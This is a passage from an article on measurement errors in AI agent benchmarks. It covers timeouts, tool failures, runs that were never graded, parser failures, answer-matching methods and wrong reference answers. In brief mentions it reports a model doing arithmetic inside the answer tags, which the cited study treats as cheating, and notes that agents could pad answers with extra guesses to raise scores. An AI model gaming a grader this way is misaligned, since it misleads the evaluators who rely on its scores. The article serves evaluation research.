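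The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software issues from real projects, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. A single evaluation would not reveal a difference of that size. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports that across 60,000 runs on a version of SWE-bench, single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this random variation, but it does not correct for a memory limit that is too tight, because the limit lowers the score of every run.

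Anthropic recommends setting two resource levels for each task: a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes in usage, but scores at the two levels should still agree within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, an upper limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

In Buchanan and colleagues' experiments, time limits had larger effects than memory. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, their repaired version, more than half of all failed runs were timeouts, and with some scaffolds the share reached about 68%. A longer limit closed a 20-point gap between scaffolds running GPT-5.4 and reduced a 30-point gap on GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points, so much of the apparent difference in ability was due to speed. Scoring a timeout as zero is correct if the task includes a deadline that matters, but it misleads anyone who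 reads the score as the share of problems the agent can solve. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and frontier models now rarely or never run out of time.

### What a 5% error rate does to a long run

Suppose a search tool fails on 5% of calls and a run makes 30 calls. If the errors are independent and nothing repeats a failed call, the chance that a run has no error is

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21.$$

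A tool that works 95% of the time thus disturbs 79% of the runs. Now let the scaffold repeat each failed call once, with the same 5% chance of failure. A call is lost only if both attempts fail, which happens in 0.25% of cases, and the chance of a run with no unrecovered error is

$$(1 - 0.05^2)^{30} \approx 0.93.$$

The improvement depends on the second attempt being independent of the first, but real outages often last longer than the pause between attempts. If a retry clears only half the errors, as with the timeouts in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, 2.5% of calls stay failed and only 47% of runs have no such call. Retries don't help if the service is down for the whole run.

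These figures show why tool errors affect long tasks most. With the same tool and no retries, a run of five calls has a 77% chance of no errors. These aren't success rates, since an agent may succeed without one of its 30 searches or fail even when all of them work. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) also notes that its fault injection affects multi-step tasks more often, because it applies the error rate to each step.

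### Checking the environment and deciding which runs count

Before opening a benchmark, the operator should run every task's reference solution through the harness, on the same machines and with the same limits the agents will get. If a solution known to be correct fails, an agent's score of zero on that task is not evidence that the agent's work was wrong. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this test to detect drift because the cheaper language models they tried as auditors agreed poorly on which tasks had drifted (kappa 0.21 to 0.41). They also raised limits that were too tight, so that the reference solution and the grader had at least 1.5 times the resources they needed.

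Replaying the reference solution can also show that a suspicious task works. *ProbeAgent* replayed the reference solutions of nine environments that every agent had failed, and all nine passed. Because websites and packages keep changing, the operator has to repeat the check before each new evaluation. Questions about the open web often have no solution that a program can replay, so someone must confirm that the evidence is still online. *BrowseComp-Plus* avoids this problem by using a fixed set of documents.

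While the agents run, the harness should log the status and duration of every tool call and the exit status of every container. It can also send test queries with known answers at regular intervals to catch some faults that status codes miss. If one fails, the harness can pause the evaluation before the fault spoils more runs.

The operator then has to separate the agent's errors from the environment's. It helps to check whether the failed call was valid, whether it fails again outside the run, whether the environment worked for other agents at the time, and whether the agent had another route it didn't try. Rosset and colleagues score process and outcome separately, which helps to find runs to check. A GPT-5 agent's success rate was higher for process than for outcome by 8 points on WebVoyager, 16 on Online-Mind2Web and 24 on WebTailBench.

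However, that gap also includes runs in which nothing blocked the agent. In an example from Awadallah and colleagues, the user asked for jobs in Madison, Wisconsin, and one of the five listings the agent returned was in another town. The run got a process score of 0.94 but a failed outcome.

Once the cause is clear, the operator can retry, void or count the run:

| Situation | Treatment |
|---|---|
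| A call fails briefly (timeout, dropped connection, ordinary rate limit) | Repeat the call after a pause, up to a fixed number of times, and log it |
| An outage, CAPTCHA or machine crash spoils the run but may clear | Rerun the whole task in a fresh environment |
| No agent can complete the task (dead site, missing hardware or password) | Void the task for every agent until someone repairs it |
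| The agent made an invalid call, gave up too early or exceeded a published limit that allows normal spikes | Count the run |

Akkil and colleagues have similar rules. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a site that the task requires, and a retry is allowed only if the failure clearly had an external cause. Bugs in the agent's own software count as failures.

The decision to rerun a task must not depend on its score. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks in a clean environment and 30% when a fault occurs, and faults affect a tenth of its runs. If the operator reruns every affected run in a clean environment, the expected score is 50%. If the operator reruns only the affected runs that failed, the 30% that passed despite the fault still count, and half of the other 70% pass on the rerun, so the expected score on this tenth is 65%. The overall score is then 51.5%, higher than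 the 50% expected with no faults.

Voiding individual runs can also distort a score. In the search example, it would discard 79% of the 30-call runs but only 23% of the five-call runs, leaving mostly short tasks in the sample. It is safer to rerun where possible and to void a task for all agents or for none. The operator should publish the number of retries, reruns and voided tasks with the score.

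Repairing a benchmark can make old scores obsolete. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show whether a change requires new runs, regrading or neither. Every agent has to be run again if the tasks, prompts or resource limits change, while correcting a grader only requires regrading the stored runs. Old results remain valid after changes to documentation and similar details.

### Are outages part of the test?

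Deployed agents also face outages and CAPTCHAs, and some researchers argue that coping with them is part of an agent's skill. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) want evaluations to measure whether an agent retries or finds an alternative after a tool error instead of abandoning the task. Kara and colleagues argue that benchmarks with perfect networks make agents look more dependable than they are. The effect of one reload instruction on WebVoyager supports their argument, since a user would care a great deal about the difference between 2% and 41%.

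The other side objects to faults that nobody controls or records. Akkil and colleagues want evaluations to minimize the effect of external constraints so that comparisons are fair, and they consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect an agent to get past a CAPTCHA on its own. According to *Bathys*, search scores are comparable only under a fixed protocol that includes the retry policy. If only one of two agents runs during an outage, the difference between their scores does not measure how well either copes with faults.

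The operator can give both sides much of what they want by reporting results under two conditions. In the clean condition, the operator checks the tools and reruns affected tasks, while in the faulted condition every agent gets the same planned faults. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy in the faulted condition by accuracy in the clean one and cap the result at 1. By this measure, the WebArena agent in WAREX scores 0.30 for network errors and 0.43 for server errors, and the WebVoyager agent scores 0.05 for network errors and 0.71 for server errors. The clean score alone would not have shown the WebVoyager agent's weakness with network errors.

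This comparison works only if the faults are repeatable. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) stores a fault plan and a retry budget with each task and replays the plan identically, but agents that take different paths may still not meet the same faults. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the fault that removed a tool took effect in only 71% of runs because in the rest, the agent never called that tool. A report should therefore include the share of runs in which each fault occurred.

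Designers of a test with two conditions also have to choose which faults to include. An agent can recover from a brief timeout, but if a site that the task requires stays down, the best it can do is report the problem. An ordinary grader gives that honest report a 0, the same score as an invented answer, so a faulted condition with permanent faults needs a grader that distinguishes the two.

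## Output formats, and runs that are never graded

An agent can finish a task with working tools and still score zero because its answer was never graded. The harness has to extract the answer from the agent's output and start the grader, and either step can fail. On one public leaderboard, the grader never ran on about half of a general-purpose agent's attempts, and the harness recorded them all as failures. Grading them afterwards raised the agent's accuracy from 30% to 43%.

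### How a finished answer gets lost

Many harnesses use a parser, a small program that picks the answer out of the model's text. It usually looks for a fixed pattern, such as a whole number between two answer tags. If nothing matches, the grader receives an empty answer and returns 0. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how long models can keep carrying out simple steps, a model wrote "39 + 51 = 90" between the tags instead of "90", and the parser rejected it.

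Parsing failures vary widely with the model and the questions. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports failure rates for a pattern-matching parser on six question-answering benchmarks. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the parser failed on 0.1% of responses to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but on 25.2% of responses to GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it failed on 3.6% of GPQA responses. With the smallest EuroLLM model, it failed on between 66% and 99% of responses on every benchmark. These are small models answering single questions, so the rates don't carry over to agents. The rates also include responses that were wrong anyway.

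Sometimes the parser finds nothing because the model never gave an answer. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) examined extraction failures on MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that most came from responses without the required final box. Few came from how the parser handled the mathematics. On another mathematics benchmark, one model's output was often unparseable at short reasoning lengths, probably because the text ended before the answer. A harness that logs only "no match" doesn't separate these cases from correct answers in an unexpected format.

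Agents often have to deliver files or records instead of a sentence, which adds ways for a correct answer to be marked wrong. The agent in *AgenticIE* (2025) extracts 12 values from a regulatory document and returns them as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. If the JSON doesn't parse, the evaluation assigns zero on every metric, however many values were correct. *STAGE-Claw* reports format errors, including malformed JSON, missing fields and wrong filenames, in 75.0% of its non-passing runs. But a run could have several kinds of error, so this doesn't show how many runs failed on format alone.

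Other runs leave nothing to grade. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) compares two public SWE-bench submissions that used the same GPT-4o model. The SWE-agent scaffold submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and the Agentless scaffold submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 points if they are left out. The larger figure isn't necessarily wrong, since a missing patch may well be the agent's own failure, but a reader who sees only the two scores can't tell how much of the gap comes from missing patches.

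### Half of one agent's episodes never reached the grader

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs the same models under different scaffolds and publishes the logs. One of its benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, has 50 customer-service tasks in which an agent handles flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models under both Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for TAU-bench, and its own Generalist scaffold, which works across benchmarks. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower. The gap appeared to come from using a general-purpose scaffold on a specialized benchmark.

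Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to how the two scaffolds end a conversation. TAU-bench computes a reward only when an episode formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a terminating tool, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer answers a message with a stop signal. The Generalist usually did neither:

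1. It worked through the task in its own loop, calling the airline's tools as needed.
2. When the loop was complete, it sent the customer one closing message and exited.
3. The simulated customer had not been waiting for this message and usually didn't answer it with the stop signal.
4. No further step followed, so the episode never formally ended and the grader never compared the database with the reference.
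5. The harness stored a reward of 0.

The grader did run if the Generalist had transferred the customer to a human during the episode. Overall, it ran on 51% of the Generalist's episodes and 98% of Tool-Calling's. The ungraded episodes contained a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so the agents had not run out of steps.

Readers could not see this from the leaderboard. Before the fault became known, HAL's page for *TAU-bench Airline* gave each entry's accuracy, cost and number of runs, but not how many episodes the grader had scored. It listed OpenAI's o3 model twice, at 54% and at 20%. Both rows had a tick showing that the HAL team had reproduced the result, but this did not rule out the fault, because rerunning the same code reproduces it.

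### Grading the missing episodes

Liu corrected the scores without rerunning any agents. Liu replayed the tool calls from the logs in the version of TAU-bench that HAL used, then applied the benchmark's own reward function to the result. Across all ten models that ran under the Generalist, accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%. For the nine models that ran under both scaffolds, the 13-point gap between the scaffolds disappeared.

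| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist as published | Generalist with all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

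The Tool-Calling column also shows accuracy after re-grading, which changed no model's figure by more than 2.5 points. The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, down from eight. Each of its entries is based on only 40 to 82 episodes, so differences of a few points mean little. The scaffolds also differ in other ways. For example, Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the model's instructions, while the Generalist has to open a file to read it.

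Most of the Generalist's gain comes from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. TAU-bench passes an agent on these tasks whenever the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing could also pass. The corrected comparison is fair because the same rule applied to Tool-Calling, but a new pass on such a task is weak evidence that the agent helped the customer.

The evidence is much stronger for tasks that require a change to the database, because an untouched database fails. The Generalist's accuracy on these tasks still rose from 28% to 33%. The gain comes from 23 ungraded episodes, which are clear grader false negatives because the agent's tool calls in each one include the required change.

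Judging from the per-model figures, re-grading turned roughly 80 of about 430 recorded failures into passes. That is a false omission rate of around 19% under TAU-bench's own rule, or 5% if only the 23 clear cases count. The corrected 43% is still an imperfect measure of skill because, according to HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or specification, such as incorrect answer keys.

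Dropping the ungraded episodes would have given a worse estimate than grading them. If the 51% also holds for these 41 tasks, the Generalist passed about 59% of its graded episodes and about 27% of the others. The graded episodes were not a random sample, because the grader ran mainly when the agent had transferred the customer to a human.

Two tests support Liu's method. Running the grader again at each recorded ending reproduced the stored reward for all 1,951 graded records. Replaying only the agent's own actions reproduced it for 97% of graded Tool-Calling episodes and 84% of graded Generalist episodes. Almost all the Generalist mismatches were stored passes that failed in the replay, so the method probably undercounts the Generalist's successes.

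### Grader actions in the agent's record

A second fault let Liu tell which episodes the grader had scored. To find the correct final state, TAU-bench's grader replays the reference solution in the environment the agent used. The environment adds every action to a single list, and HAL stored that list as the agent's actions. The grader's actions appear in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records, sometimes in the middle.

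This can mislead anyone who reads the records to check whether a zero was deserved. In 58 of them, the agent made no tool call, yet the record shows the complete reference solution, so a reviewer would wrongly report a grader false negative. Liu avoided this by comparing the list with the tool calls in the model's raw output, and recommends labelling every action with its source (the agent, the simulated user or the grader).

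Liu reported these faults to HAL on September 3, 2026, along with a third, the double counting of some model calls, which affects only costs. Within five weeks, HAL's maintainers had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. On the airline page, they now describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that is not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. The archived records and scores have not changed, and anyone who copied a score or downloaded the records earlier won't see the notes. As of November 3, TAU-bench's maintainers had not replied to Liu's report of the underlying cause.

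### A re-grade that produced new wrong zeros

Rescoring stored runs with a newer grader can also fail silently. The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, has a command for re-grading old runs with new code. When Liu ran it on public files from the telecom tasks, the success rate in four of them fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%.

The agents in these files had worked in solo mode, which also gives them the customer's tools. The command detects solo mode by checking for one specific agent name. These files used a similar name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to one of those tools returned "not found", and the final state that the grader checked lacked all the changes those calls should have made. The command printed a warning for each failed call but still reported a score. A similar file with the expected agent name kept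 its original score, which confirms the cause. Another user has proposed a fix, but as of November 3 the maintainers had not adopted it.

Even a re-grade that works properly can change what a score means. A revision of τ²-bench's banking grader turned some failures into passes and, in the runs Liu re-graded, no passes into failures. It also moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The maintainers had announced that banking scores would not be comparable across the two releases. They gave no such warning when they changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Those changes altered the verdict on 77 of 800 runs, turning some failures into passes and some passes into failures.

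Liu suggests that a re-grading command should list every verdict it changes and stop with an error if too many replayed tool calls return different results from the original run. The check on replayed tool calls would have caught the telecom fault immediately.

### Format rules that the task never stated

A parser or grader that behaves as its author intended can also reject correct work, because it enforces a rule the agent had no way of knowing. *ProbeAgent* reports unusually detailed figures on this problem. The system uses a language model to turn tasks from ten benchmarks into new test environments, each with instructions, a checker and a reference solution. The same model then reviews each environment in a separate session.

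Of 1,451 rounds of building, the reviewer found 255 in which the checker imposed a requirement that the instructions didn't mention, and 220 in which the instructions left out a rule needed to solve the task. A round could have both faults. Running the reference solution is a poor test for these faults because its author can see the checker and knows which format to use. The solution therefore passes even if the instructions are incomplete.

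Some faults remained after the review. The researchers inspected a random sample of 20 environments by hand and found one with a definite error in the expected value. Six of the 20 (30%), including that one, had either a wrong expected value or an ambiguous output format. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 52%. Some checkers compared files byte by byte, so an agent could fail over the spacing after a separator or the order of keys in a JSON file, neither of which the instructions specified.

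Such faults caused a much smaller share of failures. ProbeAgent attributes only 1.9% of its 940 failures to format, and another 3.1% to the harness. The figures are compatible because an ambiguous format harms only agents that guess a format the checker rejects, and many agents fail for other reasons first. A classifier may also attribute a failure to the agent when the agent broke a rule that the checker enforces but the instructions never stated. Because a model wrote these environments, neither rate can serve as an estimate for the original benchmarks.

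### Does obeying the format belong in the score?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should lose credit for a correct result in the wrong format. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, describes reasonable analyses that scored poorly because the next stage of the work couldn't use their format. An employer would have to repair or discard that output, so ignoring format would overstate how useful the agent is. *UniACE* (2026), an evaluation framework, also treats unparseable output as the agent's own error, grouping it with calls to nonexistent tools.

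Strict parsing can also catch a model breaking rules that aren't about how its output looks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* treats "39 + 51 = 90" as an attempt to cheat, because the model did the addition inside the tags, where only the result belonged. A lenient parser that took the last number would have accepted it.

However, someone comparing search agents wants to know which one finds the facts, and a missing tag doesn't show that. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which measures how reliably models do easy tasks, counts only wrong answers as model errors. It classes a malformed response as a harness error, along with running out of API quota. The same garbled output could therefore count as a model error in UniACE and a harness error in *Humanity's First Exam*. Smaller models also make more format errors, so a strict parser may widen the gap between a small model and a large one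 for reasons unrelated to the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

These arguments apply only to stated rules, and developers who enforce such rules in a benchmark should disclose that its score includes following instructions. A zero for breaking an unstated rule is wrong, as it was for the Maine question. An agent asked for a JSON file can't know that the checker requires the keys in a certain order, and the JSON standard attaches no meaning to that order. The Generalist's zeros were also wrong, because the model couldn't have learned from the customer's request, or from anything else in the task, how the conversation had to end for the grader to start.

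Evaluators can keep both kinds of information by publishing a strict score and a second score that accepts any readable answer. The difference between the two is the share of answers that failed only because of their format. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* comes close to this by counting format errors as failures and reporting their share separately. It also gives the model clear format instructions and worked examples first, so the remaining errors are more plausibly the model's fault. WebArena Verified instead makes the format part of the task by requesting a structured response.

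### What to log and test

Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular code repositories for evaluating and training agents. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the score. In 31 cases the software dropped such runs without any visible count, and in 11 it silently included them in the score. In the other 9 it logged them somewhere, but not beside the result. (The cases add up to 51 because one repository handles two sets of benchmarks differently.)

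Liu's main recommendation is to print the graded fraction, the share of episodes that reached the grader, beside every accuracy figure. An entry that read "accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have warned readers that something was wrong. The graded fraction also puts limits on the score. If an agent passed a share $s$ of all its runs and a share $u$ never reached the grader, then its score with every run graded must lie between

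$$s \quad \text{and} \quad s + u.$$

For the Generalist the range is 30% to 79%, which is far too wide to compare the agent with Tool-Calling. For an agent with the same accuracy and a graded fraction of 98%, it is 30% to 32%. *Humanity's First Exam* similarly reports how often each kind of missing answer occurred and how much the score would change if all of them counted as correct.

The harness therefore needs more than one code for failure. These categories separate the cases that call for different treatment:

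| Stored outcome | What happened | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The grader compared an answer with the reference and rejected it | Count the failure |
| No answer | The agent stopped or reached its output limit without answering | Count the failure, and report the number |
| Unreadable answer | The output contains an answer that the parser couldn't extract | Count it only if the agent broke a stated rule; otherwise fix the parser and regrade |
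| Ungraded | The run ended but the grader never started | Grade the stored run |
| Harness error | The harness or the model's provider failed | Rerun the task |

Most parser faults are easy to find before the evaluation starts. The operator can write a handful of correct answers in several formats each (alone, in a full sentence, in bold, with a unit, inside a code block) and check that the parser extracts the same value every time. A parser can also try several patterns in order. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the parser in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* first looks for the dataset's own answer marker, then for a boxed number, then for the phrase "the answer is", and finally takes the last number in the text. Fewer than 0.1% of responses remained unparseable.

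A parser that rarely fails to extract a value can still extract the wrong one. For example, the last rule would extract 3 from "12 eggs are left after 3 days". The test set should include some wrong answers and sentences with distracting numbers, and someone should read a sample of the responses that only the last rule could parse.

Each new scaffold needs its own test, because replaying a reference solution directly in the environment doesn't test how the scaffold ends a run. The operator can run a few easy tasks through the complete scaffold and check that the grader started each time. It is even safer for the harness to call the grader whenever a run stops, for any reason, and to store "ungraded" instead of 0 if the call fails.

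Finally, the operator should compare the checker with the agent's instructions line by line. Every rule that can cause a zero, such as a filename, a field name, a unit or the number of decimal places, has to appear in those instructions. If a rule isn't worth stating, the checker shouldn't enforce it. For instance, a JSON checker can load the agent's file and the expected file and compare their values, so that spacing and key order don't affect the score.

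## Comparing the agent's answer with the reference answer

Once the harness has extracted the agent's answer, the grader compares it with the reference answer stored with the task. Strict comparisons reject correct answers because of their wording, but loosening them lets some wrong answers pass. Sometimes the reference answer is itself wrong, and then an agent that finds the right answer usually gets a zero however the grader compares the two.

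### Six comparison methods

The strictest method is an exact match, which accepts an answer only if it matches the reference character for character. A normalised match first removes differences that rarely affect the meaning, typically by converting both texts to lower case and deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It then checks whether the results are identical. A substring match accepts any answer that contains the reference.

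Token F1 counts shared words. If the agent's answer has $a$ words, the reference has $r$ words and they share $c$ of them, then precision is $c/a$, recall is $c/r$, and F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2c}{a + r}$$

The score is 1 if both texts consist of the same words, in any order, and 0 if they have none in common. Someone has to choose the score at which an answer passes.

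A type-aware comparison treats the answer as a specific type of value, such as a date, price, duration or list. The grader converts both answers to a standard form for that type and compares the results. Finally, an LLM judge reads the question, the reference and the agent's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

The table applies each method to six correct answers and one wrong answer. The substring and F1 columns use normalised text. The last column gives the verdict a careful judge should reach, which isn't always the verdict a model gives.

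| Reference | Agent's answer | Exact | Normalised | Substring | Token F1 | Type-aware | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acadia National Park | acadia national park. | No | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 March 2024 | 2024-03-05 | No | No | No | 0.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Mumbai | Bombay | No | No | No | 0.00 | No | Yes |
| 63 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | No | No | No | 0.33 | Yes | Yes |
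| Acadia National Park | The closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park. | No | No | Yes | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| Maine, Vermont, Ohio | Vermont, Ohio, Maine | No | No | No | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 63 minutes | 163 minutes (wrong) | No | No | Yes | 0.50 | No | No |

No pass mark for token F1 separates the correct answers from the wrong one in this set. The wrong answer, "163 minutes", shares one of its two words with the reference and scores 0.50, as high as the correct sentence about Acadia and higher than the correct "1 hour 3 minutes". F1 also ignores order, which is right for an unordered list but wrong if the question asked for a ranking.

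The substring match accepts "163 minutes" because it contains "63 minutes". Matching only whole words would fix this case, but an answer that names five parks, including Acadia, would still pass.

The type-aware comparison accepts the date, the duration and the list, and rejects the wrong answer. It fails on the alias, which needs a list of accepted names, and on the full sentence, because the grader is designed to take only the value. It also depends on correct settings. The date 03/05/2024 means 5 March in the United States and 3 May in Britain, so the grader must be set to the right convention. Numbers need a tolerance, and one that is too narrow rejects correctly rounded results, as happened on CORE-Bench.

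Many benchmarks combine several methods. WebArena has three for text answers: an exact match, a substring match called "must_include" and an LLM comparison called "fuzzy_match". *WebChoreArena* (2025), a harder benchmark built on the same evaluation code, uses the same three. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests web agents on sites in the style of different eras, adds checks for numbers, for ordered and unordered lists, and for text that must not appear. It uses an LLM judge only for subjective tasks.

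If a TimeWarp task has several checks, an answer must pass all of them, so each extra check makes a false negative more likely. If three checks each independently reject 5% of correct answers, together they reject about 14%.

### Why ExCyTIn-Bench uses an LLM judge

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, test how well agents investigate simulated cyberattacks. The agent queries a database of security logs and submits a short answer, such as an IP address or an account name. When the researchers graded these answers by string matching, they saw acceptable answers fail for three reasons:

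- The agent put "The final answer is" in front of the IP address instead of giving only the address.
- The agent gave the answer in another form, such as an email address beginning with "user1" where the reference was "user1".
- The agent gave two IP addresses, only one of which was correct.

They switched to GPT-4o as the judge and gave it explicit rules for such cases. They argue that current models already struggle with the investigations, so the score should measure investigative skill, not strict formatting. Some models had so much trouble with the output format that the team also gave them extra formatting instructions.

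A substring match would have accepted all three kinds of answer, so these are arguments against exact matching specifically. But a substring match would also have accepted "user12" for "user1", and in a security investigation that mistake means accusing the wrong account.

The third case is also harder to defend than the other two, because the agent hasn't settled on an answer. Security experts told the team that narrowing a search to two addresses is useful, so the judge counts it as correct. Someone could reasonably call it a failure if the question asked for one address. If extra guesses aren't penalized, an agent can raise its score by listing more candidates without learning anything more. The instructions should therefore state how many answers the agent may give.

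### WebArena Verified

El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues kept fixed rules but changed what the rules compare. For *WebArena Verified*, which they presented at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, they audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired faulty checks. They replaced substring matching with type-aware comparisons and required agents to answer in a fixed JSON structure. The documentation, in ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, describes four fields:

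| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| task_type | Whether the agent retrieved information, changed something or navigated to a page |
| status | Success, or a code for the reason the task could not be done |
| retrieved_data | The answer, as a list of items |
| error_details | An explanation if the status is not success |

One task asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. In the sample response, the agent writes the months as "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". The grader converts these to full names in lower case and turns the counts into numbers. The answer then matches the reference and passes, whereas it would have failed an exact match because of the two abbreviations.

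ServiceNow's *Evaluation Data Types* lists similar conversions for other values. The currency type handles symbols and separators, the date type accepts several formats, and the duration type reads times written in ordinary language.

The release also removes all LLM judging. According to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, instructions for tasks that return structured data now specify the output format, so agents can see the rule the grader applies. Other instructions ask for something a fixed rule can check.

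The status codes help with grading tasks that can't be done. The original benchmark expected a catch-all "N/A", while an agent can now report that a record was not found, that it lacked permission or that the data was invalid. Grading therefore depends less on wording, though an agent that correctly recognises that a task is impossible could still lose credit by choosing a related code instead of the expected one.

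The task_type field removes some undeserved passes. In the original, an agent asked to retrieve data could pass by merely opening the right page.

The changes reduced false negatives by approximately 11% for the one baseline agent that the team evaluated. The abstract doesn't specify whether this is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. Lù and colleagues' expert labels imply a 46% false-negative rate for the original WebArena, which would fall to 41% with a relative reduction or 35% with a drop of 11 points. Either way, many correct runs would still be scored as failures. But the baseline agent may have started from a different rate, and results from a single agent don't show how much the changes help others.

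The new format also makes wrong zeros easier to find. For each answer, the evaluation file stores the original text, the converted value and the expected value, so a reviewer can see whether the conversion caused a mismatch. Because the grader uses the saved response and a recording of the browser's network traffic, an operator can regrade old runs without restarting the websites.

Reliance on network traffic creates a new kind of false negative. When a task requires a change on a website, the grader looks for the request a browser would send. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) evaluates Baya, an agent that can use a site's programming interface directly. Baya can create the forum post a task asks for, but the grader doesn't count it as a success because the expected browser request is missing. To compare Baya fairly with browser agents, the researchers kept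 the revised instructions but went back to the original WebArena's checks for many tasks.

Anyone who quotes a score on the smaller "Hard" version should name the release, because the paper's subset has 137 tasks and ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* (2026) lists 258.

### Wrong and non-unique reference answers in BrowseComp

Better comparisons don't help if the reference answer is wrong. A BrowseComp question typically gives clues that should identify one person, book or place. The writer can confirm that the reference fits every clue, but it's much harder to rule out other answers that also fit.

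The team behind *BrowseComp-Plus* came across such problems while collecting documents to support each answer. They began with BrowseComp's 1,266 questions and ended with 830. Most of the 436 they dropped weren't shown to be faulty:

- For 124 questions, OpenAI's o3 model didn't provide supporting evidence.
- For another 137, at least one cited page could not be downloaded.
- People reviewed the remaining 1,005 and dropped 175, most often because they couldn't find enough evidence in a reasonable time.

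The team also removed 42 questions that relied on Google Maps distances, which a fixed set of documents can't supply. These questions may still be sound on the live web.

There were two kinds of real fault. In the first, the clues in the question don't fit the reference answer. For example, one question asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor are different people with the same name. An agent that researches this carefully will find that the book doesn't fit. The paper doesn't give a count of these errors.

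In 13 other questions, about 1% of BrowseComp, the expected answer was ambiguous or not unique. One question asks for the username of the person who wrote a story on an internet forum. The site credits the story to three usernames, but the reference answer includes only one.

The reviewed set still contained the faulty cases reported in *FineVerify*, even after 14 annotators had spent more than 400 hours on the collection.

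In November 2026, the developers of the *Bathys* search agents published a list of eight problem entries in the original BrowseComp. Two reference answers misspell a person's name, for example "Arumah Oteh" for Arunma Oteh. One differs from the agent's answer only in its quotation marks. In four, the agent gave a longer or alternative name, such as "Parle-G (Parle Products)" for "Parle".

The eighth question has two possible answers. It asks for an actor born in the 1950s who "went to a school" founded in the 1940s, and includes clues about the actor's marriage, children and father. The reference answer is Rishi Kapoor, but Matthew Modine also fits every clue if an acting school counts as a school, because he attended the Stella Adler Studio, founded in 1949.

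A normalised match would accept only the answer with different quotation marks. A substring match on normalised text would also accept three of the longer names. It would still reject the corrected spellings, one organisation's alternative name, and Modine.

Eight questions can change a score on the full benchmark by at most 0.6 percentage points, which is less than many differences between agents. But other references may also be faulty. The developers noticed these entries while judging answers in their own evaluation, so they could easily have missed an error on a question that their agents never answered correctly.

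Looking for rival answers takes less work before a benchmark is released. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a set of 335 questions about recent events, reviewers open every page in the question writer's chain of evidence and check the reference answer against every clue. Several language models then suggest other possible answers, and the reviewers remove the question if any of them also fits. The team also leaves out facts likely to change, such as a film's total box-office revenue.

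This procedure can still miss a correct answer that none of the models suggests. If an operator later finds one in an agent's run, they can add it to the accepted answers and regrade every agent's stored runs.

### A judge that checks only for agreement

An LLM judge might seem able to notice a wrong reference, but BrowseComp-style grading forbids it to look for one. The prompt that *BrowseComp-Plus* uses calls the reference "precise and unambiguous" and gives the judge these steps:

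1. Extract the final answer from the agent's response, or write "None" if there isn't one.
2. Explain whether it differs from the reference in any meaningful way.
3. Answer "yes" if the two match, or if a number is within a small margin of error, and "no" if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity.
4. Copy the agent's stated confidence, or enter 100% if it gave none.

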